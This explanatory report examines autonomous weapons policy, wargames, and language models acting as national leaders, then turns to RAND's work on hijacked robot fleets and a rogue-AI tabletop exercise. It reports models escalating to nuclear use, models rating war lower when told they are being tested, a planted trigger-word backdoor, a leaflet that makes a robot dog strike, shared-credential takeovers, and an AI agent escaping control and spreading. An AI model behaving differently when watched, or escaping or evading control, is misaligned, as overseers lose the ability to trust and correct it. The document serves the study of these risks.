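Giving operators longer to decide is not always safer, because a crew that waits for a second opinion during a real attack may lose its air-defense battery. Commanders could reasonably choose automatic fire when dozens of missiles are incoming and manual fire when many friendly aircraft are nearby, provided that somebody is responsible for recognizing which situation they are in.

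### Drone boats off California

Even outside combat, machines can act faster than the people around them can respond. In August 2025 Reuters reported two accidents during US Navy tests of autonomous boats off California. In the first, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561* dates this to 23 June and says the drone boat had received an inadvertent command. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

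In the second accident, a month later, one drone boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, another boat hit its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage of the moving boat approaching at high speed and hitting a wave just before the impact.

Software failure and human error both played a part in the June accident, according to the database. The inadvertent command sounds like a human mistake, but the boat obeyed it while under tow. This suggests a fault in the software or the design, because locking the engine during towing would have made the mistake harmless. In the July accident, the glitch on the stalled boat was a software failure. It is less clear why the second boat did not avoid the stalled one. Its sensors may have missed the boat,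 or the people running the test may have failed to halt the other boats when the first one stopped.

Reuters relied on about a dozen people familiar with the programme and on videos of the collision. The videos show what the boats did but not who or what was at fault. Nothing in the reports suggests that either boat was pursuing a goal of its own. Both accidents fit a common combination of malfunction and mistake. Operators lost control only briefly, but a man ended up in the water as a result.

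### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Accidents of this kind are one reason to test a machine before sending it into combat. The main American policy on the subject is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. Its definition of an autonomous weapon, which the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, quotes in a 2020 article, is one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once somebody has activated it. The directive aims to prevent unintended engagements, meaning attacks on people or objects that the operators did not intend to hit. Its main requirements are these:

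- Engineers must test hardware and software under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts, and test again after significant changes.
- The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator what to do.
- Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see what the system is doing and switch its functions on and off.
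- The design must limit the consequences of a failure, and the risk that outsiders take the weapon over.
- Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces field them.

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and what is appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation. It does not require a person to approve every attack, so a weapon with a human out of the loop can comply.

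Weapons that defend a crewed base or ship against sudden or overwhelming attack are exempt from the senior review if an operator supervises them and they do not target people. The exemption is partly sensible, since nobody can debate each shot during a missile salvo, but it removes a layer of scrutiny from the weapons whose operators have the least time to intervene. These weapons must still meet the requirements for testing and clear controls. Realistic testing among thousands of friendly flights might well have exposed the Patriot's broad criteria, but it would not have given the crew more than a minute to respond.

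The Pentagon replaced the 2012 version in January 2023 with a revised text that kept these safeguards and was still in force in early 2026. Because it is departmental policy, the Pentagon's leaders can change it without a vote in Congress.

### RAND's wargame of 2020

Governments can face the same problem when managing a whole crisis as a Patriot crew does when deciding about one target. CNAS (2021), an American think tank, warned that people might lose control of escalation if combat became too fast for them to follow. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier RAND wargame that explored this problem. The game was set in a future conflict in East Asia between China and the United States with its allies. Both sides had large numbers of autonomous systems, and the players could choose how much autonomy to give them.

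In the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account of the moves, China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI decision aid, but this made little difference because the carrier was not modern enough. The United States and Japan then held a naval exercise around the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, and China only watched.

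Next, China's AI directed a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American side saw no point in this, and the blockade failed. China turned to submarines and drones, and an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship was sunk. When the allies sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China then fired missiles at the allied fleets. The fleets withdrew with casualties, and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers if play had continued.

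RAND distinguished between who makes the decisions and who is physically present. The United States and Japan mostly let people decide and sent machines into danger. RAND considers this the less escalatory mix, because people can intervene and losing a drone gives less reason to retaliate than losing people. China instead left many decisions to AI while its own sailors were exposed to danger. However, the allies' caution left China to choose when to escalate.

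A single game cannot show that the mix of people and machines caused this. China began the confrontation with aggressive aims, and its players might have behaved the same way with human advisers. People had also made up the AI's puzzling advice. To separate these causes, the organisers would have to run the scenario many times and swap the arrangements between the two sides. *Algorithmic Stability*, from another American think tank, CSIS, describes crisis games from 2023 that came closer to this because the researchers ran them as a randomised trial.

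RAND also lists inadvertent escalation caused by the speed of autonomous systems among the game's results. The published sequence of moves more clearly supports two other causes. The Americans did not understand the blockade, and attacking uncrewed craft seemed to carry little risk. The second cause lends some support to the British claim that uncrewed systems could make a crisis harder to manage. RAND called its study exploratory, and the game is best used as a source of questions, such as how a navy would respond to the sinking of an uncrewed ship, which it could decide in advance.

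### Language models as national leaders

Researchers can now repeat such games cheaply by having language models make the decisions. In an early study from 2024, which a Stanford HAI policy brief summarises, all five models tested showed some escalation, and some used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that a 2025 study found similar behaviour in twelve later models. Developers have since replaced most of those models.

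In the best-known recent experiment, *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. They played 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The 30 or so options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

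At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). The exception was evidently a game in which GPT-5.2 played itself for forty turns and neither side went beyond nuclear posturing. Models threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent of games. No model selected any of the eight options that involved a concession.

King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the same percentage for nuclear threats, which has caused some confusion. According to the paper, at least one side made nuclear signals in every game, and both sides did so in 95 per cent of games.

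GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, but only 17 per cent of the time in games without one. An evaluator who ran only the games without deadlines would have concluded that the model was fairly restrained.

Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, but a rule that simulates accidents raised its action to the maximum. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that the paper's totals mix these accidents with the models' own choices. Payne explains the accidents in his text, but the objection is fair, because a reader who looks only at the totals would think GPT-5.2 was more willing than Gemini to start such a war.

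The scoring is a bigger problem. On each turn, the side that had escalated further generally gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. The scoring therefore tended to reward escalation rather than concessions. In the real world, a government that used a nuclear weapon to gain territory would face consequences that this scoring leaves out, such as the reactions of its allies and its own public.

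*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) gives some support to this explanation. League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, placed AI players in a border dispute between nuclear powers. The players found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear war followed. The analysts ran each version only a few times, and their players could write their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu, so they do not claim to know which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model to find out.

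A much larger test found far less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the questions about crises, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers, but making nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

Part of the gap with Payne's result arises because his figure is per game rather than per decision. An average game in his tournament contained about 31 decisions. If each had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half the games would contain at least one strike. The remaining difference is still large, and is probably partly due to the scoring, the deadlines and the presence of an opponent.

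Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions, and for 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not know that a second answer might be the opposite. Models recommended nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect real differences in doctrine, and the researchers had no human answers for comparison.

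Tests can also make a model look more peaceful than it would be in use. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100, collecting 12,800 ratings. In half the cases he added one sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. The average rating fell from about 21 to 7, with a drop for every model. A defence ministry that announces its safety test in the prompt may therefore get a reassuring result that does not hold in ordinary use, though the study doesn't show that the models were deceiving anyone.

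### Simulated leaders and real command systems

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that games between language models provide evidence about those models but little about crises that people run. They suspect that the models escalate because their training texts are full of deterrence theory and public threats, while officials' private doubts about using nuclear weapons are seldom published. Payne himself writes that nobody proposes letting such models make nuclear decisions. A military system would also have its own instructions, documents and safeguards, so results from a commercial model in an invented crisis may not transfer to it.

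A model can influence a decision without making it. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* argues that AI in supporting systems, including intelligence networks, could give leaders false confidence in the information they rely on. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said people will keep control of nuclear use, but that models may still shape the options those people see. Military officials are already working with such models in exercises. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a wargame in which ChatGPT played Russia against fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives, in a crisis over a drilling platform near Svalbard.

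This reply shows that the models' tendencies are worth studying, but not that they would lead to war. Whether they would depends on what officials do with the advice, and neither Payne's games nor the benchmark included a person who could reject it. The Patriot crew accepted a wrong classification when they had a minute to decide, had been trained to trust the system and had no second source of information. Giving officers escalatory advice under similar conditions, and counting how often they refused it, would come closer to testing the danger than another tournament between models.

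## RAND's warning about hijacked robot fleets

In September 2025 RAND published *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper by Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues about the risk that an attacker could take over a country's civilian robots all at once. They raise "the possibility that millions of proliferated robots are a software update away" from serving an adversary equipped with AI. They use "robots" to mean driverless cars, drones, household machines and humanoids, but not machines that a hostile state builds for war.

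The paper is a short policy essay, and its authors ran no tests. They think robots will do more good than harm in most settings, and that existing security practices could handle the risks if manufacturers applied them properly. They worry most about AGI combined with robots that move freely, handle objects well and carry powerful computers.

### From a shared weakness to an attack on a port

Vermeer and colleagues start from the spread of robots through homes, streets and workplaces. Many of these robots have the same software and therefore the same weaknesses. In their scenario, an attacker finds one of these weaknesses and uses it to send malicious instructions, either as altered code or as commands to the AI that controls the robot. The robots then act together before anyone can regain control. Vermeer and colleagues compare this to an insider threat, in which a trusted employee turns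 on an employer, because the robot is already inside the building.

RAND's main example is a hypothetical attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks in the area, where about a million people live or work nearby. Other driverless vehicles block the highways to stop emergency services getting through, and autonomous locomotives block the railway. The attack damages a significant part of the country's petroleum refining and disrupts a third of its container shipping. Repairs could be slow if robots had already replaced many of the people with the necessary skills.

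Some steps in this scenario are much easier than others. Blocking the roads is easier because the vehicles only have to stop. A software update cannot supply explosives, so somebody has to obtain them and load them onto the machines, which gives the police a chance to notice. The drones, lorries and locomotives would probably come from different manufacturers, so the attacker would need several separate weaknesses, or one in a component that all the machines used. The paper does not identify such a component.

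Similarly, more than 100 robotaxis stopped at the same time in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, though with no sign of an attacker. The number comes from the city's traffic police, cited by Spooky (2026) in *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously*. All the cars belonged to Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu. Some passengers could not open the doors, and others were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. Some stayed inside for up to ninety minutes. Nobody had publicly explained the failure when Spooky's report appeared nine days later. China suspended permission for robotaxis for several months, according to San Vicente (2026) in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*.

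Vermeer and colleagues also conclude that robots will vastly outnumber the American federal and military staff who must protect the public from them. But they compare a worldwide count of robots with one country's workforce, and they count a warehouse trolley the same as a lorry. A better measure would be how many robots one attacker can reach through a single weakness.

### Who would take the robots

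A table in the paper sorts the possible harms by attacker. An individual might use a hijacked robot to stalk or extort somebody, commit an assault or, at worst, cause one mass-casualty event. An organised group could do the same to its rivals on a larger scale and cause several such events. A hostile state could threaten leaders and their families, keep up a campaign of violence, run a robot insurgency or even wage general war. The table includes only human attackers, and Vermeer and colleagues mention misaligned AGI only in the surrounding text, as a further attacker that might coordinate the robots.

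Most of the paper is therefore about theft, as with the stolen password at the medicine company. After a theft there would be a person to pursue, whereas a government could not count on deterring or bargaining with a misaligned AGI. The distinction matters less to a manufacturer, because either attacker needs a way in, and closing it keeps both out.

The mildest of these harms have already occurred without AGI. *Hacking Embodied AI* (2026), a report by Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence, mentions a hacker who used Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout obscenities and racial slurs. This is far less serious than general warfare, and the RAND paper does not estimate how likely any of the harms are.

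### One million robots

To illustrate the danger of shared software with invented numbers, suppose a country has one million robots, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, an average of 100 robots fail each year. The standard deviation, which measures how much that number varies from year to year, is √(np(1 − p)), or about 10, where n is the number of robots and p is the chance of failure.

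Now suppose that the robots never fail separately, but that each year there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that one bad update reaches all of them. The average is still 100 failures a year, but the standard deviation is now n√(p(1 − p)), or about 10,000. No year has close to 100 failures. Either no robots fail, or the update disables the whole fleet or turns it against its owners.

| Invented arrangement | Average failures a year | Standard deviation | What a bad year looks like |
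|---|---|---|---|
| Robots fail independently | 100 | About 10 | Perhaps 130 robots fail |
| Ten groups of 100,000, each with its own software | 100 | About 3,200 | A 1-in-1,000 chance of losing at least 100,000 robots |
| One update reaches every robot | 100 | About 10,000 | A 1-in-10,000 chance of losing all one million |

Spare robots do not solve this problem. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) calculates the effect of a shared failure on robots that would service computers in space. If there are enough spares to keep the service available 99.95 per cent of the time, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a failure shared by all the robots lowers that to about 99.85 per cent, and no number of extra robots can raise it above 99.9 per cent. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves a similar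 result for fleets of AI agents: independent losses even out as the fleet grows, but losses from a shared shock do not.

Splitting the fleet into groups with different software makes a total loss far less likely but partial losses more frequent. This works only if the groups fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared programs that different people had written to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs from AI coding agents and again found substantial overlap in failures. Robot makers that rely on the same few AI models could therefore share weaknesses even if they never share code.

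The illustration also assumes that a bad update happens by chance. An attacker looks for the weakness that reaches the most machines, so the chance that many machines fail together depends partly on how much someone wants to make that happen.

### What researchers have found in commercial robots

Several research teams have looked for such weaknesses since 2025. One of the most active teams works for Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that develops security software for robots and so has a commercial interest in the subject. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) examined the Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid robot, and found that all units shared the same secret keys and that an attacker within Bluetooth range could take full control. The robot also sent data about its battery, joints and software to outside servers every five minutes without telling its operator.

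This last finding is less firm than other accounts have made it sound. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues saw channels that could carry audio and video from the G1, but wrote that their limited inspection did not allow them to confirm that the robot was sending either. Recorded Future nevertheless writes in a caption that researchers found the G1 transmitting both.

They also called the G1's security the most mature they had seen in commercial robotics, and the longer report behind the paper, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), gives it a B+. Their comparison table lists the robot as having no hard-coded secrets, which contradicts their main finding. However, *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025), a study of Unitree's Go2 robot dog, supports their finding of shared keys, because it also found a fixed key in the software that sets up the robot.

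In a second Alias Robotics study, *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) used a human-guided AI agent to examine a robotic lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window cleaner, and reported 38 vulnerabilities. The lawnmowers all had the same credentials, which let the team reach 267 connected machines and send commands to any of them. The researchers argue that AI can now do in hours what used to take specialists months. Their evidence for this is weak, because they did not time the work under controlled conditions, and a separate human-led team got similar results on the exoskeleton in about five hours.

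The largest cases involve robot vacuums. Schneier (2026), in *Hacking a Robot Vacuum*, describes a man who tried to steer his own DJI vacuum and ended up in control of about 7,000. In July 2026 a researcher disclosed that a digital certificate from one Shark vacuum could give access to others. Rogerson (2026), in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, reports that about 674,000 devices in one region of Amazon's cloud responded to a command probe. The researcher took control of only one other vacuum, which he also owned, according to Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). SharkNinja, the manufacturer, used the same central cloud connection that had exposed the fleet to fix the flaw in all the vacuums at once, without owners having to do anything.

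An attack might also spread from robot to robot. In August 2026, Olivier Laflamme, who had worked on the lawnmower study, published a way to take over a G1 and said that one hacked robot could infect the next. According to Modern Robotics, he had tested this on two robots in one room, and Unitree has since released software that reportedly blocks the attack.

Repairs are slow for many other robots. In December 2026, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference launched a database that lists 255 flaws specific to robots. The group could confirm a fix for only half of them, compared with 90 per cent of flaws in AI software. The database includes only flaws that somebody looked for and published, so it cannot show what share of all robots is vulnerable.

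### What still depends on AGI

The findings support the early steps of RAND's argument. Manufacturers reuse keys and credentials, and a single weakness can expose thousands of machines from one maker. None of these studies shows anyone taking over robots from several makers at once or directing a large fleet in a coordinated physical task. The machines in the largest cases were capable of filming people at home but not of attacking a port.

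In the RAND scenario, Vermeer and colleagues expect AGI to make up the difference by helping attackers find weaknesses on a large scale and letting each captured robot pursue its orders intelligently without a person steering it. The lawnmower study shows that AI agents already do some of the searching. Assuming that AGI can also do the steering is a much bigger step, because although one command can stop ten thousand cars, ten thousand robots that have to get past gates, guards and unexpected obstacles must make many separate decisions.

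The paper acknowledges that experts disagree on when AGI will arrive. Its worst case also requires robots whose onboard computers can run such a system. The G1 that Alias Robotics tested has eight gigabytes of memory, about as much as a phone. An attacker could run the AI elsewhere and send the robots orders, but the attack would then fail wherever defenders cut the connection.

Planners should treat a mass shutdown and a robot insurgency as separate scenarios. A shutdown would require only a larger version of weaknesses that researchers have already found, while an insurgency would also require AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, in which officials face an attack of the second kind.

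### The pyramid and its costs

Vermeer and colleagues arrange their remedies in a three-layer pyramid. The base is safe design, with robots that can cope with damage and faults and people who monitor hazardous work. The middle layer is security against tampering and hacking. At the top are laws and incentives, including liability for manufacturers, mandatory standards and bans on the most dangerous uses. How strict the rules are would depend on what a robot can do and where it works, so a robot vacuum would be allowed in most offices but not in the Oval Office.

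California imposed a restriction of this kind in November 2026, when its Department of Motor Vehicles barred the driverless taxis of Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, from freeways. The cars had been entering work zones, which the department called "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*. Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market, including those outside California. A regulator can enforce such a rule because one company runs all the cars, but enforcement would be much harder against a million separately owned robots.

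Security software can strengthen the middle layer. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports that an AI attacker succeeded in 79 per cent of attempts against an undefended G1 and 14 per cent against one protected by the defensive system RIS. On a robotic lawnmower, the attacker's success rate fell from 75 to 8 per cent. An independent team should repeat the test because RIS comes from Alias Robotics. A defence that can block a robot's commands is also a target, and if every robot runs the same one, it becomes another component they all share.

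Least functionality is the cybersecurity principle that a system should have only the features its task requires. A hacked floor cleaner without arms can do less damage than a hacked humanoid. But specialised robots are less flexible, and people buy a humanoid so that one machine can do many jobs. Robots with specialised bodies may also still share software. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) points out that Unitree's humanoid and its robot dogs share much of their underlying software and use the same cloud service.

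### Updates by wire

Vermeer and colleagues suggest that robots should accept new software only while at rest and plugged into an authorised charging station. Strangers could then no longer alter a robot's software by radio, and a faulty update could not take effect mid-flight. But urgent software fixes would take longer to reach a drone working far from its base.

The rule would do little against the danger in the paper's headline claim. If an intruder plants malicious code in the manufacturer's official update, the authorised stations will deliver it, and most household robots plug themselves in every day. Releasing updates in stages offers better protection, because if the first 10,000 robots misbehave, the manufacturer can withhold the update from the other 990,000. An attacker could still get around this with code that waits for a later signal.

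Each robot therefore also needs some protection of its own. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) proposes a "per-robot safety floor" of functions, such as balance, that keep working without the network. It also proposes checking shared knowledge before it goes to the whole fleet.

### Shutdown channels

Stopping on the spot is the simplest response to a fault, but it frightened the passengers in Wuhan, and a drone in the air cannot do it. Vermeer and colleagues want a malfunctioning robot to avoid people first and critical infrastructure second, then move to a safe place and wait for repair. They would require robots to have receivers that let authorised people direct them or shut them down, and other receivers that respond to keep-away signals around places such as refineries.

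These requirements are in tension with the proposal to ban most other wireless reception, because each receiver gives an attacker a signal to imitate. A thief with a stolen code could ground a city's medical drones or broadcast false keep-away signals to drive delivery robots into an alley.

Researchers have already found a weakness of this kind in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces use. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity agency, warned that anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could send it commands, including the emergency stop, without logging in. Another flaw could keep the real operator from taking back control. Modern Robotics reported in December 2026 that INCIBE knew of no fix.

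After their work on the lawnmowers, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues recommend giving each robot its own credentials, which would limit the damage from a single theft. But an authority that wanted to stop a whole fleet would then need access to all the credentials, and anyone who stole them could stop the fleet too. A channel that can only order a robot to stop, and leaves the robot to find a safe place using its own sensors, would be less useful to a hijacker than one that can steer.

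### Keeping AGI out of the controller

The most ambitious proposal is to ban AGI from the software that controls mobile robots and instead use narrow AI trained for navigation and particular tasks. This would make robots less adaptable, and inspectors would need an agreed test for AGI.

The ban would also miss weaknesses in simpler models. At a 2026 conference in Taiwan, the security company VicOne showed a robot dog that it had trained to make a heart sign at a picture of a smiling woman and to take up a fighting stance at a picture of a boxer. When researchers put a leaflet with bold words about combat in front of the woman's picture, the dog raised its fists, according to iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*. VicOne had chosen both responses, so the demonstration does not show that a leaflet could make a robot do something it had never learned.

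A model can also contain a weakness from the start. DeGeurin (2026), in *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*, describes an experiment in which computer scientists at Binghamton University planted a backdoor that a secret code word activates. In RAND's proposal, Vermeer and colleagues would allow narrow controllers generated by an AGI, provided a person authorised and supervised the work. That supervisor could approve a controller without noticing a trigger hidden among its millions of numerical settings. The Binghamton scientists also built PROTEA, a system that checks for unsafe plans before the robot carries them out, as Patel (2026) reports in *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn*.

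Limits on speed, grip and torque are less ambitious, and they work whether the cause is a fault, a thief or a misaligned AI. But a slow robot gets less done, and one with a weak grip may be unable to lift a patient. A hijacker can also change a limit that is only a software setting. Using a motor too weak to crush a hand avoids this problem, because a software update can't make the motor stronger.

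## RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

Most of RAND's remedies for hijacked robots have to be in place before an attack. In 2025 RAND also studied what a government could do if those remedies failed, using a tabletop exercise in which senior American officials face a cyberattack on robots, vehicles and utilities without knowing who is behind it. Smith and colleagues, who include the lead author of the paper on hijacked fleets, published the results that October. Their main finding was that players wanted nearly opposite responses depending on whether China or a rogue AI agent was responsible.

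### The Day After method

RAND developed the method to study the spread of nuclear weapons. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes exercises in which groups of 6 to 12 people advised an imaginary American president. On "the day of", something upset the nuclear status quo, such as the loss of central control over the Soviet arsenal. On "the day after", somebody had used a nuclear weapon. The groups then went back months or years to "the day before" and considered which policies might have prevented the crisis or limited the damage.

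To find out how Washington would approach the problem, the researchers gave every group the same events. They had considered games between two sides, but these might have unfolded too differently to compare. They had also considered a literature review, which would have covered only people who publish, and interviews, which would have taken too long. A questionnaire would have produced percentages that looked more precise than they were. More than 200 people took part, and Millot and colleagues believed they had found the main schools of thought in Washington, though they claimed no statistical relevance for the results.

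The version for AGI takes two hours and requires no preparation, so RAND can repeat it with many audiences. An expert briefs 10 to 16 players on a crisis, a facilitator playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion, and a notetaker records it. The crisis then changes, usually for the worse, and the players discuss it again. Some groups finish with backcasting instead of "the day before". Rich Girven of RAND described the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". When RAND began publishing results in October 2025, it had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times.

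Smith and colleagues chose games because AGI does not exist yet and experts disagree about what would count as it, while its effects could be very large. A game can help when nobody knows which factors matter or how they are related, because the players' arguments show what they would need to know before deciding. The researchers also expect the US government to develop AGI policy through crises rather than mainly in advance. However, many of the measures the players wanted, such as shutdown switches and backup systems, would take years to install, so somebody would have to adopt the policy well before the crisis.

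### Fifty players in four groups

RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with different players each time. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, a group of cabinet-level officials who advise the president. Each player represented the interests of a post but did not have to imitate anyone who had held it.

| Run | Current or former principals | Current or former government staff | Senior analysts | Junior analysts | Total |
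|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 13 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| All | 7 | 10 | 18 | 15 | 50 |

Two-thirds of the players were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. The third committee consisted mostly of junior analysts, and the fourth entirely of current or former officials. The report's text describes all four committees as including principals, but its table lists none in the third.

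RAND invited officials from the departments of defence, state, the treasury and commerce, and from the intelligence agencies. The Department of Homeland Security is not listed, although some of the former officials may have worked there. Its absence matters because the players needed to know which infrastructure to protect, and relied on that department's list of critical sectors.

### From an unknown attacker to a rogue AI agent

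In the first turn, the players learn that a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. It targeted driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the networked controls of water and power systems. A fictional intelligence assessment reports similar attacks around the world, but the government is struggling to determine who is responsible. The players have to decide whom to suspect, how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

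A week later in the story, the players get confirmation that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. Nobody controls these agents, which have spread through cyber-physical systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They are undermining economies, armed forces and societies. Their motives are unknown, and they do not communicate with the players. The players then review their earlier advice and decide what else to recommend.

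At the start of the exercise, the machines' owners have lost control of them, and the government cannot tell whether someone else has taken control. By the second turn, it is clear that no one has. The scenario does not explain how the agents escaped, who they belonged to or how they got into so many systems. RAND's paper on hijacked fleets suggests one possible route, a weakness shared by many machines. Without these details, the exercise can help officials plan a response but gives them no early signs to watch for.

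RAND told the players to assume a world 12 to 18 months ahead with much the same politics, technology and vulnerabilities as their own. Its summary of the scenario gives a nearer date, late 2025 to early 2026.

### Mobilising against China or working with it

Every group discussed who was most likely to have carried out the attack, and the players' preferred response depended on the answer:

- If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war. They wanted an assertive response that would pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
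- If terrorists were responsible, they might need a broad international coalition, preferably including China.
- If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted to cooperate with China quickly to lock down networks and stop the agent spreading.

Smith and colleagues describe these responses as mutually exclusive. The first conflicts most sharply with the other two because they both call for Chinese help.

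The president could mobilise and send ships towards Taiwan, which would make it harder for China to exploit the confusion if it launched the attack. But if a rogue AI agent was responsible, Chinese leaders may be dealing with the same attack at home when they see American forces preparing for war. They would probably stop their engineers from sharing information with American ones, and the agent could continue to spread through both countries' networks.

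If the president cooperates with China, American engineers would tell their Chinese counterparts which systems the attack has reached and how they are isolating them. That could slow a rogue AI agent. But if China is the attacker, the Americans would have revealed their damage and defences to the enemy and lost time in the Taiwan Strait.

A simple calculation, which is not RAND's, shows how sure the president would need to be. Let *p* be the probability that China did it, *M* the harm from mobilising against an innocent China, and *C* the harm from cooperating with a guilty one. Mobilising has the lower expected harm when *pC* is greater than (1 − *p*)*M*, or when *p* is greater than *M*/(*M* + *C*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the president should mobilise once China's guilt is more likely than not. The threshold rises to 80 per cent if mobilising wrongly is four times as bad as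 cooperating wrongly, and falls to 20 per cent if the reverse is true.

Two advisers could agree that there is a 40 per cent chance China is guilty and still give opposite advice, because they disagree about which mistake is worse. An investigation that raised the estimate to 60 per cent would not bring them any closer to agreement. Players in all four runs wanted the government to invest in faster attribution, which would help most if it produced near certainty.

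Waiting for better evidence is also risky. In the scenario, attribution takes a week, and by then the agents have spread worldwide. The players said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive and preventive action, even if it was disruptive. The pressure to act would therefore be greatest before they knew whom to act against.

Attribution also involves several questions. The players wanted a reliable way to trace the agents' origin or owner, and a separate way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. If a Chinese company had built the agents and lost control of them, its engineers would probably understand them better than anyone else, so the Americans would need their help. If investigators stopped after identifying the developer, their findings could lead the president to mobilise against the most useful partner available.

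Some of this difficulty predates AI agents. In 1995 RAND used the same method for a crisis in which Iran threatens Saudi Arabia while computer and communication systems fail in the United States. In *Strategic Information Warfare*, Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996) concluded that the government might not know when an attack was under way or who was attacking, and might mistake an accident or a hacker's prank for an attack. In a shorter summary, *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace* (1996), they suggested that this uncertainty could make the military response very cautious. The 2025 players, by contrast, expected uncertainty about further attacks to make them more aggressive. The difference may come from the scenarios, since the 1995 players were deciding whether to fight in a distant region, while the 2025 players had just heard of 26 deaths at home.

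### Measures that do not depend on the culprit

The players also identified some no-regret measures:

- strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military assets, such as command and communications systems;
- isolating data centres that the attack might have compromised;
- preparing plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and driverless vehicles.

Stronger defences fit the description best because they would be useful even if no attack ever came. But officials could well regret isolating a data centre, since the attack may not have reached it and hospitals or banks may depend on it. Similarly, carrying out a plan to neutralise robots could cost a great deal, even though writing one costs little.

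These measures would give the president something useful to do while investigators worked, though they would not settle whether to mobilise against China. Most of them need preparation. According to *Planning and Preparedness*, a common finding of RAND's research is that governments must develop their crisis tools long before the crisis.

### Shutting down only the dangerous machines

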